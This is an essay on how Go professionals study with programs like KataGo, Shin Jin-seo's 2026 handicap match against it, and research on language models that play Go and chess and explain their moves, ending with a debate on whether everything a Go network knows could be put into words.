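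The moves players choose weakly suggest copying. In the earlier study by Choi and colleagues, younger players' agreement with Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but their agreement with any of its top five choices rose by only 1.8 points more. Someone who had learned what makes a move good should play good moves in general more often, while someone who had memorised the first choice would mainly play that. However, professionals probably already chose one of the top five most of the time, so that figure had less room to rise.

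Players can also use memory and understanding together. A corner sequence that is good on one board may be bad with different stones nearby, so a player who has memorised twenty such sequences still has to choose between them. Tuesdaybornwhale estimates that a typical tournament game involves no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60. The published averages mix those decisions with routine moves, so better judgement in a few decisions could improve the average as much as better memory in many routine moves.

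Researchers could better separate memorisation from understanding by looking at games where the opponent leaves a known sequence with a bad move that is too rare for anyone to have studied. A player who understood the purpose of each move could work out how to punish the mistake, while one who had only memorised the sequence would have no prepared answer. But a player could also find a good answer by calculating the next few moves on the spot, and a game record doesn't show the player's reasons.

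## What professionals say they learn

Players can give reasons for their moves, and some of the strongest have described how they study with programs and how much of the programs' advice they understand. People sometimes invent a reason for a move after playing it, so their accounts need to be checked against what happens on the board.

### Studying with a program

A professional might start with a position from a recent game or from an opening they expect to face. KataGo marks its top candidate move with a blue spot. The player follows the predicted continuation until a move looks wrong or unnecessary, tries the reply they would expect to refute it, and sees KataGo's answer and how the score changes. Then they go back and try another move.

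According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, does this every morning and for most of his waking hours before a match. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says.

KataGo does not explain why a move works. Suppose it recommends leaving a corner unfinished and playing on the far side of the board. The player tries the obvious punishment in the corner and finds that it loses two points for the attacker. It might fail because the corner group can escape along the side, because the attacking stones are weak themselves, or because of a ladder. The player has to think of these explanations and then change the position to test them.

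In an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, described a disciplined way to learn from KataGo. Morse first forms a theory, for example that a different order of moves should gain half a point, and then tests it. If KataGo instead shows a loss of three points, Morse looks for the reason and revises the theory. Before strong programs existed, players needed access to stronger players to do this, which often meant going to Asia. Morse warns against looking at the program's answer first, because the player then has no theory to test. Weaker players have also become far too confident that a move is right once KataGo recommends it.

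Knowing the recommended move without the reason for it can be harmful. KataGo's estimates assume that both sides will keep playing as well as KataGo does. A move that starts a difficult fight may gain two extra points if the player finds the next ten moves, but lose the game otherwise.

### The cost of passing

A player can get closer to a reason by asking what would happen if they did nothing. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The Cost of Passing*, turned this question into a measure of how urgent it is to move. For the position *s*<sub>i</sub> after *i* moves, they define

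$$c_i = \mu_{s_i} - \mu_{\text{pass}(s_i)}$$

Here μ is KataGo's estimate of Black's score lead, first with Black to move and then after Black passes. The sign changes when it is White's turn. The calculation works with any program that estimates the score, but it doubles the number of positions to evaluate.

Suppose Black is 3 points ahead with the move and would be 8 points behind after a pass. Passing loses 11 points, which is within the usual opening range of 10 to 13. If Black would instead be 30 points behind after a pass, passing loses 33, so something on the board is urgent. KataGo's best move for White after the pass shows the danger. This gives the player a familiar kind of reason, such as "Black has to play here because otherwise White kills the group."

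In a quiet game, the cost falls in a roughly straight line from about 12 points on an empty board to zero at the end. It rises above this line for both players during a fight, and for only one player when the other makes a threat. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen define a player as having sente, the freedom to choose where to play, when that player's cost is on the line. A player whose cost is well above it has to respond. In one game between two KataGo networks, the cost stays high throughout a ko fight. White wins the ko but has to use a move to finish it, and after move 236 the cost drops back to the line with Black to play, so Black has sente.

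This definition could serve as the rule for labelling sente that Tomlin and colleagues lacked, but someone would still have to decide which moves in each game meet it.

The measure also gives a value for having the move. If the move is worth *x* points to whoever has it, a player who passes goes from *x* points ahead to *x* points behind, so passing loses 2*x* points. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen apply this to a game entering the endgame, where Black has 40 points of secure territory, White has 30, and the unfinished areas are equal. It is White's turn, and passing would lose 7 points, so having the move is worth 3.5. White also gets 6.5 points for having moved second. These figures give White 30 + 3.5 + 6.5 = 40 points, the same as Black, although Egri-Nagy and Törmänen conclude that White is about a point ahead.

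A third use is to judge how well someone played. If a player would have lost 1,000 points in total by passing on every turn, and their moves kept 950 of those points, they score 95 per cent. This score makes some allowance for difficult positions, unlike the statistics of professional move quality.

However, the number of points a player would lose by passing describes the whole position rather than any particular move. In an opening where passing would lose 12 points, a dozen different moves might each be worth nearly 12, and the measure does not show why KataGo prefers one of them. It works best on threats, which professionals mostly see for themselves.

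### What Lee and Shin say they understand

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, said at a conference in Seoul on 9 September 2026 that if a program suggests ten moves, understanding about three of them is enough to make someone a top-ranked player. He added that after studying programs for years, players understand them much better and have begun to play a distinctly human game again (Jang Min-kwon, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*).

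Three in ten is Lee's impression, and he did not explain how he would tell that a player understood a move. If it is right, the best players in the world do not understand most of what the programs recommend. This fits Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang's failure to explain AlphaGo's extra corner exchange.

Lee also described the gap between himself and Shin as the difference between heaven and earth. He said he would now need handicap stones against Shin, which he attributed to the enormous progress of AI. But Lee is 17 years older than Shin and has been retired for seven years, so programs are not the only likely cause.

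Shin's moves match the programs' choices more often than other professionals' do. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League put his rate at 37.5 per cent, and Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* gives the average as 28.5 per cent. These figures do not measure understanding, since a player can copy a move without knowing its purpose, or understand a program's recommendation and still choose a simpler move.

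Shin writes in his autobiography, quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, that a brilliant move is no longer the same as the blue spot, which is only the correct move. He sees real study with AI as imagining and calculating moves beyond its recommendations. Morse says that Shin, when commenting on his own championship games, sometimes points out a KataGo recommendation he believes is a mistake. A player who only copied KataGo would have no basis for such a judgement, though Shin could be wrong about some of these moves.

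These remarks are mostly about how players study, rather than which ideas they have gained. Morse gives a more specific example. Players used to complete a corner sequence once they had started it, but they learned from the programs that almost any sequence can stop early if a move elsewhere is worth more. This idea applies to many positions, and a teacher can state it and a student can test it in a new position. It also fits the way AlphaGo usually leaves out the last exchanges of the 3-3 invasion. As with the invasion, though, players had to put the idea into words themselves.

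Morse thinks top players now memorise fewer long sequences and rely more on the principles behind them. Choi and colleagues found professionals converging on a few corner sequences, but their data end in 2021, so both could be right. Morse and Lee both say professionals have largely stopped applying what they learn from AI when they play each other.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two handicap stones. He had five hours per game, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four graphics cards. He lost the first game and won the next two.

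Early in the first game, KataGo approached a corner from an unusually long way off. According to Morse, Shin took this as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him rather than the best moves. He played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, and lost. KataGo has a handicap mode that favours moves a weaker opponent will struggle to answer. It was trained by pitting versions with more search against versions with less. But the organisers had apparently left this mode off, so Shin was probably mistaken about the reason for the move, despite having studied KataGo for years.

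Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves and almost five hours. In one corner the players followed a famously complicated joseki. Shin had memorised the correct replies from KataGo beforehand, so he played it without a mistake. The joseki also filled a large area, which left less of the board on which he could lose his lead. Later he survived a fight.

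In the third game Shin avoided fighting and built territory along the top and in the centre. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 99 per cent, according to Lee Geon (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*. Morse says Shin deliberately gave up some points to keep the position simple.

Kim Mi-jeong (2026) notes in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승* that the estimate had also reached 99 per cent in the first two games before Shin lost ground. That figure assumes play at KataGo's level, so Shin had to judge for himself which positions he could handle.

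### What the match shows about learning

Passing loses a player 12 points, which gives a rough value for the two-stone handicap. Moving first on an empty board is worth half of that, or 6 points. Two handicap stones are equivalent to Black playing, White passing and Black playing again, so the pass adds another 12. The total of 18 agrees with Morse's estimate of 18 to 18.5. Kim Mi-jeong reports that KataGo received 18.5 points in compensation, but that would have cancelled the handicap. Morse puts the compensation at half a point.

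Shin therefore lost about 13 points of his starting advantage in the second game and 6 or 7 in the third. In an interview the next day with Kim Eun-young (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, he said that he did not think he had beaten AI, and that without a handicap a person can hardly hold out even when playing their best. He said he had mainly gained confidence that people can narrow the gap.

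Professionals usually lose to programs even with a two-stone handicap. FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90 per cent of its online games against them on these terms, and those who beat it normally win by half a point or a few points at most. If Shin had had a 10 per cent chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been about 3 per cent. But the online games allow one minute per move, while Shin had five hours. KataGo also played without its handicap mode, and Morse thinks that mode could have won it the second game.

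PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first person to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine had already beaten it without a handicap, using the ring attack. Morse says Shin did not use that attack, so his wins are better evidence of skill at ordinary Go.

*Live in the Future* argues that Shin won by abandoning the machine-like style that had made him number one. Shin said after the match that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that building the game in his own style mattered more. But the corner sequence in the second game came directly from KataGo. Shin seems to have copied KataGo where he had memorised the replies, and avoided its style of fighting where he would have had to find them himself. Deciding when to copy takes some understanding of KataGo and of his own limits.

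Some of what Shin understood may apply only to KataGo. At his press conference, he said that KataGo's pursuit of perfection can be a weakness, because the program does not gamble when it is behind. This is useful against KataGo with its handicap mode off, but it would not help him choose a better move against another professional.

The match also doesn't show how much Shin learned from KataGo and how much he could have done anyway. He says the program played a large part in his rise to world number one around 2020, but he also points out that everyone else was studying with it, so access to KataGo cannot explain why he is so far ahead of them. He may ask it better questions, or he may be more talented. The match was three games by one exceptional player, and there is no comparable match from before he began studying with programs, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

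## Language models that play Go and give reasons

Professionals who study with KataGo have to work out the reasons for its moves themselves. A language model that played as well as a strong Go program might be able to give those reasons. Since 2025, researchers have built models that choose good moves and discuss them in ordinary prose, but the explanations still need checking because a model can play the right move and explain it wrongly.

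### How LoGos learned to write about its moves

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) describe LoGos, a language model that reads the list of moves played so far, analyses the position in words and chooses the next move. They started from two general language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They took 10 million positions from more than 5 million game records and used KataGo to generate the best moves, expected continuations and win rates. They then used a template to turn this data into short texts that state whose turn it is, go through several candidate moves and pick the best. They added 100,000 positions with comments by professionals and strong amateurs. They also included worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems so that the model would learn to reason at length.

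After this stage, the models chose an acceptable move in 60 to 70 per cent of test positions. Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers for each position, a formula scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If the move is one of KataGo's ten best, the score is

$$r = c \;-\; 0.1\,\frac{10\,|\hat{w}-w|}{1+10\,|\hat{w}-w|} \;-\; 0.2\,\frac{10\,(w^{*}-w)}{1+10\,(w^{*}-w)}$$

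Here *c* is 1 for KataGo's first choice, 0.8 for its second or third and 0.6 for the rest. *w* is KataGo's win rate for the move, *ŵ* is the win rate the model predicted, and *w*\* is the win rate of the best move. Suppose the best move has a win rate of 55 per cent, and the model picks the second-best move, which has 52 per cent, but predicts 57 per cent. It loses about 0.03 for the poor prediction and 0.05 for the weaker move, so it scores 0.72. Any other move scores 0.1 if the answer has the right format.

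The formula does not score the explanation, so a false remark lowers the score only if it leads to a worse move. Every remark about the position could be false, and the answer would still score 0.72. Ma and colleagues say that a reward for correct terminology would be hard to add, because no language model understood Go terms well enough to judge their use. Training still affects the explanation indirectly, because it reinforces the whole answer. If writing out certain continuations tends to lead to better moves, the model will write them out more often.

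LoGos became a strong player. On a benchmark of 1,000 positions, the smaller model chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.1 per cent of the time and the larger one 88.6 per cent. A version of KataGo trained to imitate professionals and top amateurs scored 87.8 per cent. The benchmark is lenient, since a version that imitates beginners scores 67.4 per cent. But Ma and colleagues found that scores on it closely follow the results of games between the models.

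LoGos was weaker late in the game, when it had to work out the position from a long list of moves. In one game against a program of about mid-level professional strength, it was well ahead for 160 moves, then lost over the next 40. Adding a grid of the current board to the input largely fixed this problem.

### Right moves with wrong explanations

Explanations are hard to score automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, trained an earlier language model partly on explanations from Go books. It learned to predict the board after a given move with at least 96 per cent accuracy. They scored its explanations mainly by how much the wording overlapped with the books'. Training raised this score from 0.28 to about 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. Overlap is a poor measure of whether an explanation is true, because swapping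 "Black" and "White" in a sentence can make it false while barely changing the score.

Ma and colleagues instead asked strong amateur players to judge 226 of LoGos's answers. The players accepted 96.5 per cent of the moves, but Ma and colleagues calculated that only 55.6 per cent of the explanations were correct. Of the 218 answers with a correct move, 121 had a correct explanation, 60 an ambiguous one and 37 a wrong one.

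The players also rated the explanation correct in four of the eight answers where the move was wrong. Eight is too few answers for a firm conclusion, but the players may have been judging whether the explanation described the board accurately rather than whether it justified the move. They were told to rate the explanation's accuracy, with no distinction between the two.

Some of the errors are simple. LoGos correctly recommended D17 in one opening but called it a star point, although the star point is next to it at D16. In another, it described a stone at F17 as a knight's move from one at D17, but the two stones are on the same line with one empty point between them, which players call a one-space jump.

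The ambiguous explanations are harder to deal with. In one position, a player would say that the move at O4 cuts Black's stones apart and punishes Black for overreaching. LoGos wrote that the move neutralised Black's offensive and established a solid base. This explanation isn't exactly wrong, but a student could not use it to find a similar move in another game.

Even an answer that Ma and colleagues present as a success has this problem. Black has played one stone, at the star point in the upper right corner, and LoGos considers three replies, each in a different empty corner or at a different point of the same one. It gives all three the same win rate, 52.3 per cent. It then prefers D4, partly because of the proverb "corners first, then sides", which it has just quoted in favour of D3. The proverb is sound, but it applies equally to all three moves and so is no reason to choose between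 them. The answer also describes one of the replies as "attaching", which means playing right next to an enemy stone, when the only stone on the board is twelve lines away. (The original is in Chinese, so the translation could be to blame for that word.)

### Two boards that differ by one stone

A model may use a Go term correctly for the wrong reason, and human judges can miss this. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) tested for this problem with pairs of boards that differ only in the location of one stone. They first trained the smaller LoGos model further on 9,398 commented moves from the Go Teaching Ladder. The resulting model writes a Go term, a win rate and a short comment for any proposed move.

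In one of their pairs, Black is choosing between two moves. Move A is beside a group of five white stones, and four black stones below that group are in danger. Move B takes an important point elsewhere. On the first board, A leaves the five white stones with one liberty, so it is atari. If White ignores it, Black captures all five and rescues the four black stones. White has to answer, which makes A a sente move and leaves Black free to play B next. Black's chances stay roughly even whether Black plays A first or goes straight to B.

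On the second board, one black stone is in a different place, which gives the white group an extra liberty. Counting liberties shows that A now leaves the group with two, so it is no longer atari. White can play elsewhere, and Black has lost the chance to play B in time. Playing A drops Black's win rate to about 3 per cent, whereas playing B at once would have kept the game even.

Chen and colleagues built 1,000 such pairs from professional games, using KataGo to check the value of each move. A's win rate averages 48.0 per cent when it is atari and 4.6 per cent when it is not. The model received the current board as a grid along with the list of moves, so it did not have to reconstruct the position.

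The model labelled A correctly on both boards in only 14.6 per cent of pairs, below the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each board. Its usual mistake was to call A atari on both boards, which it did in 58.1 per cent of pairs. In the few pairs where its label for A changed between boards, it nearly always changed in the right direction. It also recognised that B was not atari on either board in 91.8 per cent of pairs, so it was not guessing. The model seems to respond to something that often accompanies atari, such as a group that is short of liberties, without working out whether exactly one liberty is left.

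Group size also mattered. When a move put a single group in atari, the model recognised this 69.8 per cent of the time for groups of two stones and 58.0 per cent for groups of five or more.

The model's wrong labels went together with wrong evaluations. Chen and colleagues compared the win rates it predicted for A and B, and counted a preference only when one was above 50 per cent and the other below, because many of the predictions were close to 0 or 100. On the second board, where A is a serious mistake, the model had wrongly called A atari in some cases, and it preferred A in 90.8 per cent of those that showed a preference. When it had correctly said that A was not atari, the figure was 50.0 per cent. The model rarely showed a preference, so these percentages come from only about 65 and 22 boards.

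The label may cause the preference, since the model writes "atari" before it produces the win rate. Alternatively, the same misleading shape may produce both the label and the high win rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association and did not test for a cause. A researcher could do so by replacing "atari" with another term and letting the model continue, which is similar to activation patching but changes words instead of activations.

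Chen and colleagues also note that they tested only one model, and that their training may have contributed to its errors. In 45 per cent of their training examples, the win rate was below 1 per cent or above 99, which may have taught the model to make extreme predictions. The model also had to give its label immediately, without the long analysis that LoGos normally writes first. It might do better if it could count the liberties in words before answering.

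### The reason given and the reason for the choice

Suppose a model writes, "Black should play A because it puts the white stones in atari." This is false on the second board in each pair.

On other boards, the claim that A gives atari is true but is a bad reason to play there. Chen and colleagues collected 500 positions in which A gives atari but White gains more by abandoning the stones and playing elsewhere. In one, A threatens two white stones but leaves Black with a win rate of about 1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a move at B. Someone who checked only whether the claim was accurate would approve it. The model preferred B in fewer than half of the clear cases from these positions.

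On the first board of the pair, the sentence is true and a good reason for playing A, but it may not be why the model chose the move, and a student who saw only that board could not tell. Chen and colleagues' figures show that in four out of five pairs where the model correctly labelled A atari on the first board, it also labelled A atari on the second, where the atari was gone. The number of liberties therefore probably did not determine the label.

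A model can also state its real reason for a move when that reason is a bad one. During the long game that LoGos lost, it wrote that it had to respond to Black's challenge at H8, and played nearby. KataGo preferred H16, on the other side of the board. Ma and colleagues think LoGos learned to answer locally from its training games, where doing so is often right. If they are right, LoGos gave its real reason for a poor move.

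LoGos writes its analysis before it names a move, but it may settle on the move before it starts comparing alternatives, and write the comparison because its training texts contain one. In three full answers that Ma and colleagues reproduce as successes, LoGos chooses the first move it discusses. Their sample of the training text also puts the best candidate first.

Some evidence suggests that training on written analyses helps. When Ma and colleagues replaced the analyses in the first stage of training with moves alone, the smaller model never reached 50 per cent on the benchmark, even after reinforcement learning. But the analyses also gave the model more information about each position, including several good moves and how play would continue. The continuations might help while the proverbs and the talk of balance do nothing. Ma and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could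 do so by altering one part of an answer, for example by swapping the win rates of two candidate moves or deleting a proverb, and seeing whether the final move changes.

A student who wants to understand ordinary Go better may not need the model's real reason for a move, because any true statement that gives a good reason is useful. The real reason matters much more to someone hoping to learn an idea that only the program has. LoGos learned its vocabulary from human comments, and its training doesn't reward it for describing what it has learned from KataGo. If its explanations are separate from the way it chooses moves, they can only repeat what commentators already knew.

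### Chess models that explain their moves

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) took a more direct approach in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, joining a small language model to a strong chess network from the Leela Chess Zero project. Extra layers let the language model draw on the chess network's internal activity at 15 depths. Bhaskar and colleagues trained these layers on questions whose answers a computer can check, such as which pieces stand on a certain file or which could give check after a given series of moves.

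The combined model, called QUEEN, then learned to write explanations by training on 15,000 examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model. In each of seven further rounds, QUEEN explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded a merged explanation if the chess program Stockfish found that its moves were illegal or worse than those in QUEEN's first attempt. QUEEN then trained on the rest. As with LoGos, the quality of the prose did not affect which explanations were kept.

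QUEEN ended up playing at about the level of a typical grandmaster in fast online games. Bhaskar and colleagues compared it with general models that had plenty of time to reason:

| Model | Rating | Predicted lines without a mistake | Use of chess concepts (1 to 5) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2,697 | 66.6% | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 63.0% | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 61.5% | 3.61 | 4.99 |
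| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 47.1% | 2.94 | 4.96 |

QUEEN is easily the strongest player of the four, but it has the lowest score for describing moves with the right concepts and without inventing things. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that when QUEEN wrongly reports a tactical pattern, the error can survive the merging step and enter its next round of training. They also trained a version whose first training examples were simple templates filled in from Stockfish's old hand-written formulas. After three rounds it was rated 2,497, compared with 2,346 for QUEEN at the same stage, so strong play did not require good prose at the start.

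GPT-5.6 Sol scored the explanations for concepts and fluency, and it gave its own the highest marks. It may be biased toward its own style, although QUEEN had learned to write from Sol's examples. No human players rated the explanations, and nobody measured whether reading them improved anyone's chess.

QUEEN is still weaker than the chess network it draws on. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words, which they call "verbalization debt", a term from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026). But QUEEN's rating rose by 138 points in the last round, so some of the gap may be due to unfinished training.

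Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether QUEEN simply copies the network's top move and makes up a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from the network 538 times. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it does not show that QUEEN's stated reasons are its real ones, because a model can make its own choice and still invent the reason afterwards. In the sample explanation they print, QUEEN's chosen move appears near the beginning and the defence comes after it, so the defence cannot have influenced the choice.

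A simpler arrangement is to let a general model use a chess program. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* gave five general models access to Leela Chess Zero, which returned its five best moves with evaluations and likely continuations. GPT-5.1 performed best overall. A general model could use KataGo in the same way. The moves it recommended could then be as good as KataGo's, but it would have to guess the reasons for them from the evaluations and continuations, as professionals do now.

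### General models on Go problems

The general models in Ma and colleagues' comparison are out of date. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3 per cent on the Go benchmark, far below the version of KataGo that imitates beginners. More recent evidence comes from Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, who gave newer models 600 life-and-death problems. The easy ones suit players of 11 to 15 kyu, who are still near the beginning, and the hard ones suit amateurs of 5 or 6 dan. The models either chose from four possible first moves or had to find the move themselves. These are the percentages of correct first moves:

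| | Easy, four choices | Easy, no choices | Hard, four choices | Hard, no choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 65 | 33 | 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52 | 28 | 34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 | 16 | 32 | 6 |
| KataGo, 200 visits | 97 | 49 | 58 | 43 |

Gemini did better than KataGo on the easy problems without answer choices, but the comparison is probably unfair to KataGo. The language models were told that the problem was local, while KataGo received only the stones and could play anywhere, so it may often have rated a move elsewhere on the board more highly. On the hard problems, which offered four choices, the language models scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

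Bai and colleagues also analysed the models' written reasoning by sorting it into a tree of moves and replies. On the easy problems without choices, 82 per cent of Kimi-K2.5's tree followed from wrong first moves. In the failed attempts they examined, models lost track of the stones, misread coordinates, overlooked the opponent's replies or repeated themselves without making progress. A model can also reach a correct first move through unsound reasoning, which the scores do not measure.

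The models were also inconsistent when the board was rotated or reflected. Bai and colleagues gave each model ten problems and asked only for the letter of the chosen move. The models gave the equivalent answer just 60 per cent of the time after a 180-degree rotation and 64 per cent after a mirror reflection.

They also tried LoGos on the problems. It often played as if it were in a full game, moving elsewhere on the board instead of settling whether the group lived or died, so they left it out of their analysis of reasoning. A model can therefore choose good moves in full games and still be little help to a student with a local question.

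Stronger general models have appeared since, but apparently no one has published a test of how well they play Go or explain it. They may do much better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was already far ahead of the other language models on the easy problems. Even if they do, it will be difficult to check whether their explanations match the real reasons for their moves, because Gemini and some other commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning. An outside researcher therefore cannot change a line of the original reasoning and see whether the move changes.

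## Could everything a program knows be told?

Language models often explain Go moves wrongly, but this may only mean that nobody has built a good enough explainer. Alternatively, some of what a Go program knows may be impossible to put into words. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Filan turned the question into a practical challenge, to "know everything that the best go bot knows about go". It drew more than a hundred online comments, many about what the challenge meant.

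### Filan's challenge

The bot could be KataGo, a stronger program if someone had access to one, or a new program designed to be easier to understand, as long as it was just as strong. Knowing everything about last year's best program would not count, but Filan offered a "silver medal" for understanding any program that had been the best at some point after the challenge began.

Someone who could explain everything a program knows should be able to predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves, without running it. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like it without copying its numbers.

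Nobody has come close to telling everything a Go program knows. Wang and colleagues learned how KataGo handles an opponent who mirrors its moves by testing it against one, and nobody predicted that KataGo would misjudge ring-shaped groups before an attacking program exploited the weakness.

Filan thought success would take a "massive heroic effort" of at least ten person-years. In reply to objections, Filan relaxed some conditions. An inexact description of the program's responses would be enough if it captured the relevant details, and people could use a computer program for help, as long as they had written it themselves and it was not a copy of the bot. The knowledge could include rules such as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Working out what it means for a program to know something was part of the challenge.

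### Knowledge with no shorter form

A commenter called interstice thought the challenge was probably impossible. Much of a program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board that happens to predict the winner. The weights are whatever numbers predict best, so they need not follow any pattern, and the shortest way to state them may be to list them all. A person who did one multiplication every five seconds would need about 28 hours to evaluate a single position, and the total would not explain why one side was likely to win.

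*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes a similar argument. Three rules are enough to be unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Perfect play in Go needs so many rules that nobody knows the number, and their importance falls off slowly, so however many a player has learned, the rest still matter a great deal. They point out that people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success. In their view, people really understand only the few pages of code that train a Go network.

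The size of Go does not settle whether everything a program knows could be told. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and a short calculation gives the winner of any position, however large the heaps are. Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a Go position, but they allow that someone may find one. Even an endless list of rules can start with useful ones. For example, players learned from the programs that a corner sequence can usually stop early, which applies to a great many games.

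Much smaller networks give a better idea of how hard a complete account would be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trains tiny networks on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines an explanation of such a network as an estimate of its accuracy based on studying its structure rather than on trying it on examples. Each surprising fact that the explanation relies on adds bits to a total, with one bit for a yes-or-no check that could easily have gone either way. Any accuracy that the explanation fails to account for adds more. By this measure, the researchers fully understand the network if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it.

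The smallest network in this family has 10 adjustable weights and handles lists of two. Its explanation needs 14 bits to give the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 to compare certain combinations of them, and 22 to specify that two pairs of combinations are almost exactly equal. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training had to supply, and the explanation correctly predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

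ARC's researchers also more or less understand a network with 32 adjustable numbers, but not one with 432 that handles lists of ten. They worked out what five of its 16 internal units do, but most of the others have too many connections to separate. In August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully. Leela Zero has about 100,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the 432-number network.

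The researchers could nonetheless build a better network for lists of ten by hand. It leaves out each number in turn and finds the largest of the rest. In the list 3, 8, 5, leaving out the 8 gives 5, the second largest. The handmade network is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for the trained one. So a person can write a program that is at least as good as the original without knowing how the original works. If someone wrote a program by hand that was as strong as KataGo, that would not prove they knew what KataGo knows.

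A shorter description is not necessarily an explanation, though some computer scientists hold that to understand something is to compress it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that a shorter record of what the astronomer Tycho Brahe already understood would not have advanced anyone's understanding of the heavens. Similarly, an ordinary file-compression program could shrink KataGo's network without teaching anyone about Go.

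Another comment in the discussion gave a starker example, the chess endgame table, which lists every possible position with a few particular pieces and the result of each under perfect play. The table is never wrong, but it contains no plans or reasons. People can understand the program that builds the table but could not memorise the table itself, and it is unclear what else there would be to understand.

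People may still be able to get ideas out of a chess endgame table. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, proposed a method that automatically divides an endgame, such as king and queen against king and rook, into stages with different objectives and learns a separate way of evaluating positions for each stage. The aim was to play like a human expert, who reaches each goal reliably but not always by the fastest route. Such a plan would be less precise than the table, but a student could remember it. A Go program could be useful in the same way even if it had no concepts of its own, but the concepts would then belong to whoever worked them out.

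### What "know" could mean

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that "know" means something different for a network than for a person, so it doesn't follow that a person can know what a network knows. He thought that saying a network knows something was too loose a description to support a demand for *everything* it knows.

A commenter called ACrackedPot gave the example of a game that a program lost in training, which may leave no trace except that one connection is 1 per cent stronger. Someone who finds this out learns a fact about the network but nothing about Go, and would have to simulate the rest of the network to see what difference the change makes. ACrackedPot concluded that the network does not really know anything, because it has no model of the game as a person does. Filan disagreed, because KataGo's search plays out possible continuations, and thought even a network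 without search might have such a model.

Richard Ngo suggested that knowing something means having a mental model that matches reality fairly well and makes that thing fairly easy to extract. By this standard, a trained network knows many things about Go, much as a dog knows many things about running. Ngo thinks the program that trains the network lacks this knowledge of Go, even though it contains the rules.

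The definition depends heavily on what counts as easy, because anyone with unlimited time could work out the result of every position from the rules. The commenter ESRogs imagined a bot that trains for a million years before it plays. A human player knows more about Go than the bot does before this training and less than it does after it. Filan replied that the task might be to find out what a program always knows, and to have a quick way of finding out what it knows at a given moment. For KataGo, the first part would cover the network's general knowledge and the second would cover the results of a search.

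DirectedEvolution, another commenter, proposed measuring knowledge by how accurately a person predicts the bot's moves. Someone could predict them perfectly by running a second copy of the bot, so the test would have to forbid that. But a person who could predict every move unaided would be at least as strong as the bot, because they could play those moves themselves. The test is harder than matching the bot's strength, since the person must also predict which move the bot will choose when several are equally good.

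Donald Hobson explained in a comment why this is too strict. A second program trained in nearly the same way from different random starting numbers would play about as well but often choose different moves. Predicting those choices would require knowledge of accidents in the training, not of Go. Another commenter, gjm, suggested that details which differ between similar, equally strong programs may not be part of what a program knows. Researchers could test this by training several versions of KataGo and studying what they have in common. However, the versions might share mistakes, and one might have a good idea that the others lack.

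### Answering questions, one at a time

Nisan, another commenter, doubted that anyone could hold all of a strong program's knowledge in their head at once. A more modest goal would be a system that correctly explains any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a similar goal, or an enormous written account of which a person could understand any one part. Endgame tables are easy by this standard, because the system only has to report that a position is a win for White.

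This partly avoids the problem of the 20,000 weights, since an answer could mention only the features that matter most in the current position. The answer is short and useful if three features account for nearly all of the evaluation. But if the evaluation depends on thousands of features with small effects, the system can accurately report that, and a student will learn very little from it.
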